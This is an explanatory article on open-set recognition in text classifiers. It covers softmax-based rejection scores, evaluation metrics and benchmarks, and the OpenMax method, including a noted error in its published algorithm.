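# Open-set recognition in text classifiers

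## What open-set recognition is and how it is measured

Open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into a fixed set of classes while rejecting those that belong to none of them. The classes in a classifier's training data are its known classes, and all others are unknown classes. Text classifiers encounter unknown classes wherever people can write freely, such as when a customer asks an assistant for a service the company does not offer, or a newspaper covers a subject with no existing label. Walter Scheirer and colleagues formalised the problem for images in 2013, and most research since then has focused on images. *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* (2026) still describes the work on text as underdeveloped by comparison.

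### Why an ordinary classifier cannot refuse

A banking assistant might have three known classes: checking a balance, transferring money and reporting a lost card. If a customer types "Will it rain tomorrow?", the question fits none of them.

The classifier behind such an assistant is usually a transformer, a neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. BERT, a common choice in this research, has 12 in its basic version. The network splits the message into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector and updates the vectors layer by layer. From the output of the last layer it forms a single vector *h*, the representation of the message, which has 768 numbers in the models that Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) compared in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* The classification head then computes *Wh + b*, where *W* is a matrix of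 learned weights and *b* a vector of learned offsets. The result is one raw score per known class, called a logit. Finally the softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the question about rain produces logits of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11, and the customer gets an account balance. Logits of −3.0, −4.5 and −4.9 would have given the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probabilities of the three known classes always sum to 1, so no message can push all three towards zero. Shu, Xu and Liu (2017) proposed an open-set text classifier in *DOC*, and they give this normalisation as the reason that a softmax layer cannot reject an input.

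A rejection method gives each input an anomaly score, which should be higher for unknown inputs than for known ones, and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score is based on the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the predicted class. A low MSP suggests that the input is unknown. Other methods compute the score from the logits, the last layer's representation, the representations in all the layers, or the way the representation changes from one layer to the next.

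### The task and its neighbours

Shu and colleagues define the task as classification with *m* + 1 possible answers, the *m* known classes and "rejection", after training on examples of only the known classes. Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026) list three kinds of error in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*. In a false acceptance, the system assigns an unknown input to a known class, as with the rain question. In a false rejection, it rejects an input that belongs to a known class, such as an oddly phrased request for a balance. In a misidentification, it accepts an input from a known class but assigns it to the wrong known class.

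Better boundaries between the known classes do little against false acceptance. A linear classifier cuts the space of representations into halves, and each half runs on without limit. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, point out that such a classifier grows more confident with distance from the boundary, so an unknown input far from every training example can receive a known class "with very strong evidence". Scheirer's group called the region far from all training data open space, and the risk of assigning a known class there open space risk. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) restate the definition in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*:

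$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here *f(x)* is 1 where the classifier assigns a known class and 0 where it rejects, *O* is the open space, and *S* is the whole space. Suppose one feature runs from 0 to 100, all training examples of a single known class lie between 10 and 20, and everything outside that range is open space. A classifier that accepts every value above 5 accepts 95 units, 85 of them open, so its risk is 85/95, or 0.89. One that accepts only values from 8 to 22 has a risk of 4/14, or 0.29. Tightening the region further lowers the risk but starts to reject members of the class, so the full objective adds a weighted term for ordinary training error to the open space risk. Geng and colleagues call the formula a qualitative description, and in 768 dimensions researchers use it to guide the design of a method, not to calculate the risk.

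Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the field closest to open-set recognition. It decides whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data; inputs from the same distribution are in-distribution (ID). Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that for ordinary classification the two fields tackle the same problem and differ mostly in their conventions: they build their benchmarks differently, and open-set work discourages extra training data from outside the known classes. Their literal definitions still differ, however. A balance request phrased in unfamiliar slang is out of distribution, but it belongs to a known class, so the assistant should answer it.

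Detecting misclassified inputs is a separate problem from open-set recognition, and *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats it as one. A message halfway between "transfer" and "balance" is hard to classify, but it still belongs to a known class. Older classifiers with a reject option abstain in such cases but, as Geng and colleagues note, still assume that one of the known classes is right.

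Open-set recognition rejects an input as "none of these" and does nothing more with it. Open-world recognition, which Bendale and Boult (2014) defined in *Towards Open World Recognition*, also labels the rejected inputs and adds the new classes to the classifier. Yang and colleagues describe novelty discovery as searching for new categories in a pool of unlabelled data that the system receives in advance.

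### What can be unfamiliar about a text

The slang example shows that a text can be new in more than one respect. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, split the features of a text into semantic features, which depend on the label, and background features, which do not. A semantic shift changes what the text is about, so that its class is new, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. A background shift changes style, source or genre while the classes stay the same. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on IMDB film reviews may be given GoodReads book reviews, where "best" and "beautifully" mean the same as before but "book" replaces "movie". Research on images has a similar term, covariate shift, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines as a change in the inputs that does not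 change the relation between input and label.

Open-set recognition should reject on semantic shift. Whether it should also reject on background shift depends on the use. Yang and colleagues allow for this in high-risk settings such as medical images, but normally expect a classifier to handle background shift, and it often does. For example, a model that Arora and colleagues trained on sentences from film reviews was slightly more accurate on Yelp's reviews of businesses (94.4%) than on text like its training data (93.8%), so rejecting the Yelp reviews would have discarded mostly correct answers.

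Unknown inputs also differ in how far they lie from the known classes. Near unknowns closely resemble a known class, while far unknowns come from a different topic or dataset. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues tested both on the banking requests in CLINC150, a benchmark for digital assistants. They kept ten kinds of request as known classes and withheld five similar ones as near unknowns, so that "freeze account" was unknown while "account blocked" was known. The far unknowns were requests unrelated to banking. With five training examples per class, RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, detected 97.0% of the far unknowns but only 78.4% of the near ones, at the same accuracy of 83.8% on the known classes. They chose the near unknowns to be confusing, so the gap reflects a hard case rather than an average one.

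Papers define "near" and "far" differently. *OpenOOD* (2022), an image benchmark, calls data "near" if it has only a semantic shift and "far" if its style has obviously changed too. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) train on news and count tweets on similar topics as near, although tweets are written quite differently. *OpenAutoNLU* (Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for building text classifiers, uses four grades, ranging from withheld classes in the same category as a known one to random strings of letters.

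### Two ways to build a test

Real unknown inputs are hard to collect beforehand, so researchers simulate them. One way is to hold out some classes during training. Shu and colleagues took 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from 20 discussion groups, trained on 5, 10 or 15 of the groups and tested on all 20. They averaged over ten random draws because the result depends on which groups are held out. Researchers still turn topic collections such as Yahoo Answers, AGNews and DBPedia into open-set tests this way, according to Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026) in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*.

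The other protocol trains a classifier on all of one dataset and takes the unknown inputs from another. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) trains classifiers on film reviews, newsgroup posts or short questions. For each classifier, the unknown inputs can come from any of the other datasets, from image captions or from sentences in a translation corpus.

Unknown examples from a foreign dataset usually make an easier test than withheld classes, because they also differ from the known examples in length, vocabulary, punctuation and source. A detector can score well by picking up any of these differences without detecting the new class itself. To measure the effect of such surface differences, Arora and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts to separate known from unknown examples, with both labelled. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a random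 unknown input gets a higher anomaly score than a random known one, where 50% is guessing. The classifier scored between 96.7% and 100% on twelve pairs of different datasets for the same task, and 72.0% on withheld classes of a news dataset.

But held-out classes do not guarantee a hard test. The same word counter scored 99.6% at separating withheld classes of DBPedia, a collection of Wikipedia texts in 14 distinct categories. Hendrycks and Gimpel found a similar spread using MSP as the score. They got 75% for five withheld newsgroups, but 92% and 95% for withheld subjects in two collections of Reuters news, about the same as for foreign reviews (94% and 95%). How close the withheld classes are to the known ones matters as much as the protocol. Arora and colleagues also object on practical grounds to importing text from another task altogether, because people usually know what a system is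 for and few would send it such a text.

### Scoring a system that can reject

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of open-set recognition. In the test with 5 known newsgroups out of 20, about 75% of the test documents are unknown, so a system that rejects everything is right about 75% of the time. Papers on text therefore tend to report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes with equal weight. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of inputs assigned to the class that belong there) and recall (the share of the class's inputs that the system finds). Shu and colleagues count rejection as one more class, so the system that rejects everything has an F1 of 0.86 on rejection and 0 on each of the five known classes, for a macro-F1 of 0.14.

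Macro-F1 weights every class equally, so poor rejection barely lowers it when there are many known classes. Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, tested MSP with a threshold of 0.5 on a set of banking queries, with 58 of its 77 classes known. The known classes had an average F1 of 84.36 and rejection had an F1 of 39.23, but macro-F1 was still 83.60 because rejection was only one of the 59 classes averaged.

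Geng and colleagues object to counting the unknowns as a class, since the system had no examples to learn it from. They would compute precision and recall over the known classes only, where an unknown input wrongly accepted into a known class still lowers that class's precision. That is defensible, but it doesn't show the rate of missed unknowns. Separate figures for known and unknown inputs are more informative. Arshinov and colleagues tested their library on Banking77, the same collection of queries, and report a macro-F1 of 0.912 on the known classes and an F1 of 0.433 on the unknown inputs.

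Unlike all these figures, AUROC does not depend on a threshold. If two unknown messages have anomaly scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and three known ones have 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the unknown message scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 83%. AUROC measures only how well the score ranks unknown inputs against known ones. It does not measure misidentification, so papers often report accuracy on known classes beside it. Some use a joint measure instead. For example, *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* reports the area under the open-set classification rate curve, which shows how both the recognition of known classes and the rejection of unknown ones change with the threshold.

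AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, also covers all thresholds, but it depends on how common the positive class is, and therefore on which class is treated as positive. For the five withheld newsgroups, Hendrycks and Gimpel report a detector with an AUROC of 75%. Its AUPR is 92% with known inputs as positive and 45% with unknown inputs as positive, compared with 84% and 16% for random guessing.

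FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at a single threshold, the one that catches 95% of the positive class. Arora and colleagues treat unknown inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of known inputs flagged as unknown when the system catches 95% of the unknown ones. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey of work on models that link images and text, treats known inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs accepted as known when the system accepts 95% of the known ones.

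The two conventions can give very different FPR95 values for the same scores. Imagine 100 known messages with scores spread between 0.2 and 0.5, and 100 unknown messages, 90 of them above 0.5 and 10 below 0.2. Catching 95 unknown messages takes a threshold below 0.2, which flags every known message and gives an FPR95 of 100%. Accepting 95 known messages takes a threshold just under 0.5, which lets through only the 10 low-scoring unknown messages and gives an FPR95 of 10%. FPR95 values from two papers therefore can't be compared without checking which convention each paper follows.

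### When unknown inputs are rare

AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on the proportion of unknown inputs, but precision, the share of flagged inputs that are really unknown, does. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 messages, of which 200 (2%) are unknown, and its detector catches 95% of the unknown messages with a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 190 unknown messages and 980 of the 9,800 known ones, so its precision is about 16%. On a test set with 5,000 messages of each kind, the same detector would flag 4,750 unknown and 500 known messages, a precision of about 90%.

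If 2% of messages are unknown, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.9% for half of the alarms to be correct. The rarity of unknown messages probably also explains part of the low F1 of 0.433 on Banking77. Arshinov and colleagues included only about as many unknown messages in the test set as there are messages in one of the larger known classes, so false alarms across dozens of known classes can outnumber correct rejections even when the false-alarm rate is modest.

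## The softmax threshold baseline of 2016

The simplest rejection method sets a threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability the classifier assigns to its own answer, and rejects any input whose MSP is below it. Every softmax classifier already computes this number. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the method in 2016 as a baseline for later methods to beat. The question about rain in the previous section had an MSP of 0.73, so a threshold of 0.8 rejects it, while a threshold of 0.7 accepts it and the customer gets an account balance.

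The threshold has to come from data. An operator who has examples only from the known classes can score a held-out set of them and pick the value that 95% exceed. This keeps false rejections to about 5%, but it doesn't show how many unknown messages the classifier will accept.

The method needs no retraining, no examples of unknown inputs and no access to the network's internals. It is also fairly robust to the choice of network. In the benchmarks of *CORE* (2026), scores computed from the classifier's output were the group that performed most consistently across architectures. *AP-OOD* (2026), which proposes a newer detector, still describes MSP as perhaps the best-known approach.

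### The first experiments on text

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on images, speech and text. Their text classifiers were tiny by current standards. Four of them classified whole texts. Two of these were linear classifiers on word vectors of 30 or 50 numbers, and the other two were one-layer networks on a bag of words, which records the words in a text but not their order.

| Known classes | Unknown inputs | Classifier | AUROC | Mean MSP of unknown inputs |
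|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | Linear, 30-number word vectors | 75% | 65% |
| 6 Reuters subjects | 2 other subjects | One layer, bag of words | 92% | 72% |
| 40 Reuters subjects | 12 other subjects | One layer, bag of words | 95% | 47% |
| Positive and negative IMDB reviews | Product reviews | Linear, 50-number word vectors | 95% | 62% |
| Positive and negative IMDB reviews | Snippets by professional film critics | Linear, 50-number word vectors | 94% | 63% |

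Unknown texts still received high probabilities. A classifier that gave six Reuters subjects equal probability would have an MSP of 17%, but unknown stories averaged 72%. With two classes, the MSP cannot fall below 50%, so a threshold of 50% would never reject a review. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore warn against reading the MSP as a direct measure of confidence. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average probability of 91%. The score is useful because unknown inputs tend to rank below known ones, even when both have high values.

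The baseline's weakest result on text came from a part-of-speech tagger trained on newswire. Its maximum softmax probability (MSP) distinguished tweets from newswire with an AUROC of 80%, but weblogs with only 61%. The mean MSP on weblogs was 93%. Weblogs contain the same parts of speech as newswire, so this was a background shift, with little that an open-set classifier should reject.

### What softmax discards

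Suppose two messages to the banking assistant produce the logits (5, 1, 0) and (2, −2, −3). The second set equals the first with 3 subtracted from every logit. Subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so both messages have an MSP of 0.976. No threshold on the MSP can accept one and reject the other, even though the second message's top logit is much lower.

The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps the overall level of the logits:

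$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{z_i}$$

For the first message the exponentials sum to 152.1, which gives an energy of −5.02. For the second they sum to 7.57, which gives −2.02. Higher energy suggests an unknown input, so a threshold of −3 accepts the first message and rejects the second.

The logarithm of the MSP equals the top logit plus the energy. Liu and colleagues observe that known inputs tend to have a higher top logit and a lower energy, so adding the two cancels part of the signal. Their example is an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A known image and an unknown image of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

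Liu and colleagues also argue that training lowers the energy of known inputs and that energy follows the probability density of the training data. This argument has a gap because the usual training loss, minus the logarithm of the correct class's softmax probability, also stays the same when a constant is added to every logit. Adding a different constant for each input could change all the energies without changing the loss. Training therefore often lowers the energy of known inputs, but the loss does not guarantee it.

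In their experiments, when the CIFAR-10 detector accepted 95% of known images, it also accepted 51% of unknown images with MSP and 33% with energy, averaged over six sets of unknown images. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six sets.

A third score, MaxLogit, uses the top logit alone. The difference between the three comes down to how they treat the runners-up. Let *r* stand for a term that grows as other logits approach the top one:

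$$r = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq \max} e^{z_j - z_{\max}}\Big)$$

If *r* is the negative logarithm of the MSP, the negative energy is the top logit plus *r*. Close competition between classes therefore makes an input look less familiar under MSP but more familiar under energy. For example, a message with logits (5, 5, 0), which fits two known classes equally well, has an MSP of only 0.50, but its energy of −5.70 is lower than that of a message with logits (5, 1, 0), which clearly fits one class. Which score works best varies. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), MSP did best on one image network, energy on another and MaxLogit on a third.

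Energy is also less reliable when some classes have higher logits than others whatever the input. If the "balance" logit is high for nearly every message, it lowers the energy of unknown messages too. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit, measured on known data, before computing the energy.

### Temperature scaling

Another adjustment, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a constant *T* before the softmax. A *T* above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together without changing the predicted class. People often use temperature scaling to calibrate classifiers. When a calibrated classifier gives its answers a probability of 0.8, for example, 80% of them are correct.

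Temperature scaling cannot restore the information that softmax discards. With *T* = 2, the messages with logits (5, 1, 0) and (2, −2, −3) still have the same MSP, now 0.82 instead of 0.976. With only two known classes, temperature scaling also leaves the ranking of inputs, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, because the MSP then depends only on the difference between the two logits.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how inputs rank. At *T* = 1, logits of (3, 0, 0) give an MSP of 0.91 and logits of (8, 6, 0) give 0.88, so the second input looks less familiar. At *T* = 10, the values are 0.40 and 0.44, and the order reverses. As the temperature rises, the closest competitor has less influence, and the ranking approaches a ranking by the gap between the top logit and the average logit.

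This may partly explain the success of ODIN, a 2017 method. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes its score as MSP with temperature scaling. ODIN also makes small changes to the input. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, ODIN accepted 36% of unknown images, compared with 51% for plain MSP, though the test does not separate the effect of the temperature from that of the altered inputs. Liu and colleagues recommend leaving *T* at 1 for the energy score because raising the temperature made it worse.

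Calibrating a model on known data also does not guarantee how it will behave on unknown data. Huo et al. (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, point out that a poorly calibrated model can stay overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, and regard thresholds as useful baselines rather than complete solutions.

### Hard to classify or unknown?

A more basic objection is that the MSP measures uncertainty about which known class is right, rather than uncertainty about whether any of them is. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A message that could be either a "balance" or a "transfer" request has a low MSP although it belongs to a known class. "Transfer me to a human" belongs to no known class, but its MSP may be high because it contains the word "transfer", which distinguishes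 transfer requests from the other classes.

Li and colleagues demonstrate both errors on images. Photographs that contain several known objects have a low MSP because more than one label is right, and the scores separated them from unknown images with an AUROC of only about 60%. As an example of the opposite error, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as for real trucks. Energy and MaxLogit have the same problem. All three scores depend on the last layer's representation, so an unknown input with the same representation as a known one gets the same score.

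The 2016 results only partly support the objection. On the 15 known newsgroups, maximum softmax probability (MSP) separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 89%, compared with 75% for separating known from unknown groups. In the Reuters and IMDB tests, however, it detected unknown inputs better than it detected errors. A low MSP can therefore be a good sign of an unknown class when the classes differ enough.

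Li and colleagues' only test on text is weaker evidence than it looks. They used a version of BART, a pretrained transformer, trained on Multi-NLI to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on known data. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known pairs, MSP also accepted 95.6% of pairs from another dataset, SNLI, which is no better than guessing. But an open-set classifier should normally accept those pairs, because SNLI has the same three labels and differs mainly in background, with sentences that come from image captions. The second dataset, QNLI, is a fairer test because it derives from a question-answering task. MSP accepted 82.6% of its pairs and energy accepted 88.3%, both poor results.

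### Is a good classifier enough?

The main reply to these criticisms is that researchers had been testing MSP on weak classifiers. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained image classifiers on standard benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for rejecting unknown ones. They then changed only how they trained the classifier, using longer runs, stronger data augmentation and label smoothing. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, this raised the AUROC of MSP from 57.7% to 82.7%. ARPL + CS, a much more elaborate method, had a published AUROC of 78.2% and reached 82.5% with similar training improvements. Much of the apparent progress over MSP may therefore have come from better classifiers.

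Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. With unlimited data, the usual training loss leads to a perfectly calibrated classifier, so they expect a more accurate classifier to be better calibrated and its low probabilities to be more informative. But calibration concerns only inputs that belong to a known class, so the explanation also requires inputs from new classes to look like hard examples of known ones, an assumption that Li and colleagues reject.

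The correlation was also weaker on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Across many kinds of network, it was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. The similar classes lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points. Li and colleagues later compared 54 image models and found that accuracy and the AUROC of MSP rose together up to an accuracy of about 75%. Above that, AUROC varied more from model to model, and the pretraining data influenced it more.

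For text, the best support for the reply comes from Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They trained classifiers to label film-review sentences (the SST-2 dataset) as positive or negative, and used MSP to detect text from five other datasets, including newsgroup posts, image captions and sentences from a translation corpus. The table gives averages over these five datasets, and FPR95 here is the false-alarm rate on known sentences.

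| Classifier | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6% | 54.2% | 88.4% |
| Convolutional network, word2vec vectors | 85.3% | 69.5% | 66.9% |
| LSTM, word2vec vectors | 87.5% | 49.3% | 92.2% |
| BERT Base | 91.9% | 88.1% | 33.0% |
| BERT Large | 93.6% | 88.4% | 30.5% |
| RoBERTa | 95.6% | 88.7% | 43.0% |

The pretrained transformers in the last three rows did far better than the older models. On newsgroup posts, the bag-of-words model had an AUROC of 17%, so it was usually more confident about posts on motorcycles or computer hardware than about film reviews. RoBERTa had an AUROC of 90% on the same posts. The good results that small models had in 2016 did not extend to every pair of datasets.

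But accuracy does not explain how the models ranked. The LSTM, which reads a text word by word, was more accurate than the convolutional network, which combines short runs of words, yet its AUROC was 20 points lower and no better than guessing. RoBERTa was the most accurate model but raised more false alarms than either version of BERT. Hendrycks and colleagues call greater accuracy a flawed explanation of the transformers' robustness and suggest that large and diverse pretraining data partly explains it.

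Their unknown texts were also all far from the known ones. In the banking test of the previous section, the same RoBERTa model caught many fewer near unknowns than far ones. A good classifier helps MSP a great deal, but its accuracy does not determine how well it rejects requests that closely resemble a known class.

### MSP and energy in recent comparisons

Recent work on images confirms that the network matters more than the choice between MSP and energy. *Open Horizons* (2025) compared both scores on three pretrained networks without retraining them. Replacing ResNet-50 with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, raised AUROC from 60% to 84% with MSP and from 65% to 87% with energy. Replacing MSP with energy raised it by only 5 points with ResNet-50 and 3 points with CLIP.

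A stronger network still makes many errors when the unknown images come from the same source as the known ones, which removes easy clues. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its unknown images from ImageNet's own validation set. Among eight networks and 21 scores, the best pairing was DINOv3-7B, a large recent model, with a distance-based score. That pairing accepted 64.4% of the unknown images while accepting 95% of the known ones.

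Despite its advantage elsewhere, energy performed worse than MSP in the most direct recent comparison on text. *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* trained BERT and GPT-2 to assign abstracts of scientific papers to 132 subject categories and withheld another 44 categories from training. It measured accuracy on known and unknown abstracts together, using a threshold chosen on a validation set that contained both. MSP reached 0.320 with both models, MaxLogit reached 0.319 with BERT and 0.311 with GPT-2, and energy reached 0.172 and 0.174. Energy also had the smallest area under the open-set classification rate curve, a measure that does not depend on a single threshold. With BERT, the area was 0.167 for energy and 0.251 for MSP.

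The large number of classes may have hurt energy, because many low logits can add up. If the top logit is 5 and the other 131 are all 1, the others together contribute more than twice as much as the top class to the sum of exponentials. Energy has also done poorly on safety data, where *Trust The Typical* (2026) reports false-positive rates that typically exceed 80% for energy and two distance-based scores.

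All the scores on the scientific abstracts were poor, which the paper attributes mainly to the small, old models and the overlap between subjects such as statistics and mathematics. A preliminary run with eight categories reached 0.752. The paper's measures also penalise known abstracts assigned to the wrong category, so a weak classifier scores badly however well it rejects. This fits the view that better classifiers would help. But classifiers with similar accuracy can differ widely in how well they reject. In a comparison on CLINC150 in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026), RoBERTa caught 58.1% of the out-of-scope requests and the language model Claude caught 85.6%, although the two were about equally accurate on the known classes.

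## OpenMax and distances from class averages

MSP, MaxLogit and energy each reduce the logits to a single number. OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult (2015) proposed for images in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, compares all the logits with those typical of the predicted class. The more they differ, the more of that class's logit OpenMax moves to an extra class called "unknown".

Bendale and Boult argue that a threshold on softmax rejects uncertain predictions, not unknown classes. Their main evidence is fooling images, which people can't recognize but a network assigns to a class with near certainty. Because softmax depends only on differences between logits, an image can get a high probability for "hammerhead shark" just because its logits for everything else are very low. Real photographs of hammerheads also raise the logits for other sharks, whales and large fish, and fooling images seldom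 reproduce that pattern. The conference version of the paper (Bendale and Boult, 2016) includes a fooling image that got a probability of 1.0 for "baseball" from softmax and 0.00 from OpenMax. A real baseball got 0.94 from both.

### The average logits of a class

Bendale and Boult call the vector of logits for an input its activation vector. OpenMax leaves the trained network as it is and adds a calibration stage:

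1. Run the training examples through the classifier and keep the ones it classifies correctly.
2. For each class, average the activation vectors of these examples.
3. Measure how far each example lies from its class average.
4. Fit a Weibull curve, described below, to the 20 largest distances in each class.

Suppose the banking assistant's correctly classified balance requests have average logits of (9, −2, 1) for "balance", "transfer" and "lost card". A new message has logits of (6, 2, 1). The first logit differs from the average by 3 and the second by 4, so the message's Euclidean distance from the average is 5. Bendale and Boult combined Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors, but Euclidean distance alone worked about as well.

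Whether a distance of 5 from the class average is too far depends on the class, because balance requests may be much more alike than reports of lost cards. Bendale and Boult found that classes differed too much for a single distance limit, so OpenMax gives each class its own curve.

### Why extreme value theory

OpenMax uses the least typical members of a class to estimate how far from the class average an input can be and still belong. These members are few, so a curve fitted to all the distances would mostly describe the ordinary ones. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. Its central result is that, for a wide range of distributions, the extremes of large samples follow one of a few standard curves. OpenMax can therefore estimate where a class ends without modelling the full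 distribution of its distances.

The Weibull curve is one of these. Its distribution function converts a distance *d* into a probability that the input is an outlier for the class:

$$F(d) = 1 - e^{-\left(\frac{d-\tau}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}}$$

Here *τ* shifts the curve, *λ* stretches it and *κ* sets its shape. The probability is 0 for distances below *τ*. If the curve for "balance" has *τ* = 2.8, *λ* = 2 and *κ* = 2, a distance of 5 gives an outlier probability of 0.70.

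The theory needs large samples, which image collections can supply. In the notes to their *OSDN* code, Bendale and Boult describe a category with 1,300 training images, 1,224 of them correctly classified. The 20 images farthest from the class average are 1.6% of those correctly classified. In a text class with 25 training examples, the 20 farthest would be most of the class, and the curve would no longer describe extremes. The banking test with five examples per class could not supply 20 distances.

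### Moving part of a logit to "unknown"

When a new input arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and revises the top *α* of them. For the class at rank *i*, with logit *v<sub>i</sub>* and distance *d<sub>i</sub>* from its class average, the revised logit is

$$\hat v_i = v_i\,\bigl(1 - w_i F_i(d_i)\bigr)$$

The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is largest for the top class and falls with rank. A balance request should be far from the average lost-card report, so the distance is informative only for classes with high logits. Whatever OpenMax removes from the known classes it adds up to form the logit for "unknown":

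$$\hat v_0 = \sum_i v_i\,w_i F_i(d_i)$$

Softmax then runs over all *m* + 1 logits. The system rejects the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

If OpenMax revises only the top logit of the message with logits (6, 2, 1), using a weight of 1, the outlier probability of 0.70 reduces that logit from 6 to 1.8 and moves the remaining 4.2 to "unknown". Softmax over the new logits (1.8, 2, 1 and 4.2) gives "unknown" a probability of 0.80, so the system rejects the message. Plain softmax on the original logits gave "balance" a probability of 0.98.

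If balance requests instead had average logits of (8, 0, −1), the same message would be only 3.46 away from the average. Its outlier probability would be about 0.1, and its logits would become 5.4, 2 and 1, with 0.6 for the unknown class. "Balance" would then get a probability of 0.95. The MSP is the same in both cases because it doesn't use the class average.

### An error in the printed algorithm

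The revision formula above follows the paper's text, not its printed algorithm. Line 3 of the algorithm, in both versions of the paper, calculates the factor that multiplies each logit as

$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\, e^{-\left(\frac{\lVert x-\tau_i\rVert}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}}$$

The text describes scaling the Weibull distribution function, but the exponential in the printed line is 1 minus that function. The exponential is close to 1 for typical inputs and close to 0 for outliers, so the line does the opposite of what the method requires. With a weight of 1, it would cut the top logit of the typical message from 6 to 0.6 and that of the outlier only to 4.2, and the system would reject the typical message instead of the outlier. The printed weight is also a problem because it is 0 for the last class to be revised, so with *α* = 1 nothing changes.

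Two later papers that extend OpenMax, discussed below, repeat the exponential. The documentation for *MeROS*, a PyPI package based on OpenMax, mentions apparent "inconsistencies/errors/typos" in the OpenMax paper, and the package uses its own rule instead.

*OpenNet*, the code for Hassen and Chan's 2020 paper on open-set recognition, follows the text of the OpenMax paper. It is written for TensorFlow 1.3 and takes its Weibull fitting from Bendale and Boult's repository. It multiplies each revised logit by 1 minus the weighted outlier probability, with weights (*α* + 1 − *i*)/*α* that start at 1 for the top class. The worked example uses this rule. Unlike the OpenMax paper, OpenNet also sets every unrevised logit to zero, which would raise the probability of "unknown" in the example from 0.80 to 0.89. Bendale and Boult's repository has no numbered releases; according to ecosyste.ms, an index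 of open-source software, it was last updated on 30 April 2018. Results labelled "OpenMax" may therefore come from slightly different algorithms.

### What the proof bounds

Bendale and Boult also offer a proof that OpenMax limits open space risk, which a threshold on softmax does not do. Multiplying the logits (6, 2, 1) by ten moves the message far beyond any balance request, yet raises its MSP to almost 1. Under OpenMax, the greater distance pushes the outlier probability towards 1, so nearly all of the top logit goes to "unknown".

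The proof relies on a compact abating probability, an estimate of class membership that falls as an input moves away from the training data. A threshold on this estimate therefore encloses a limited region. The Weibull outlier probability rises with distance, so the probability of membership falls. Bendale and Boult conclude from earlier theorems that a threshold on the probability of "unknown" limits open space risk.

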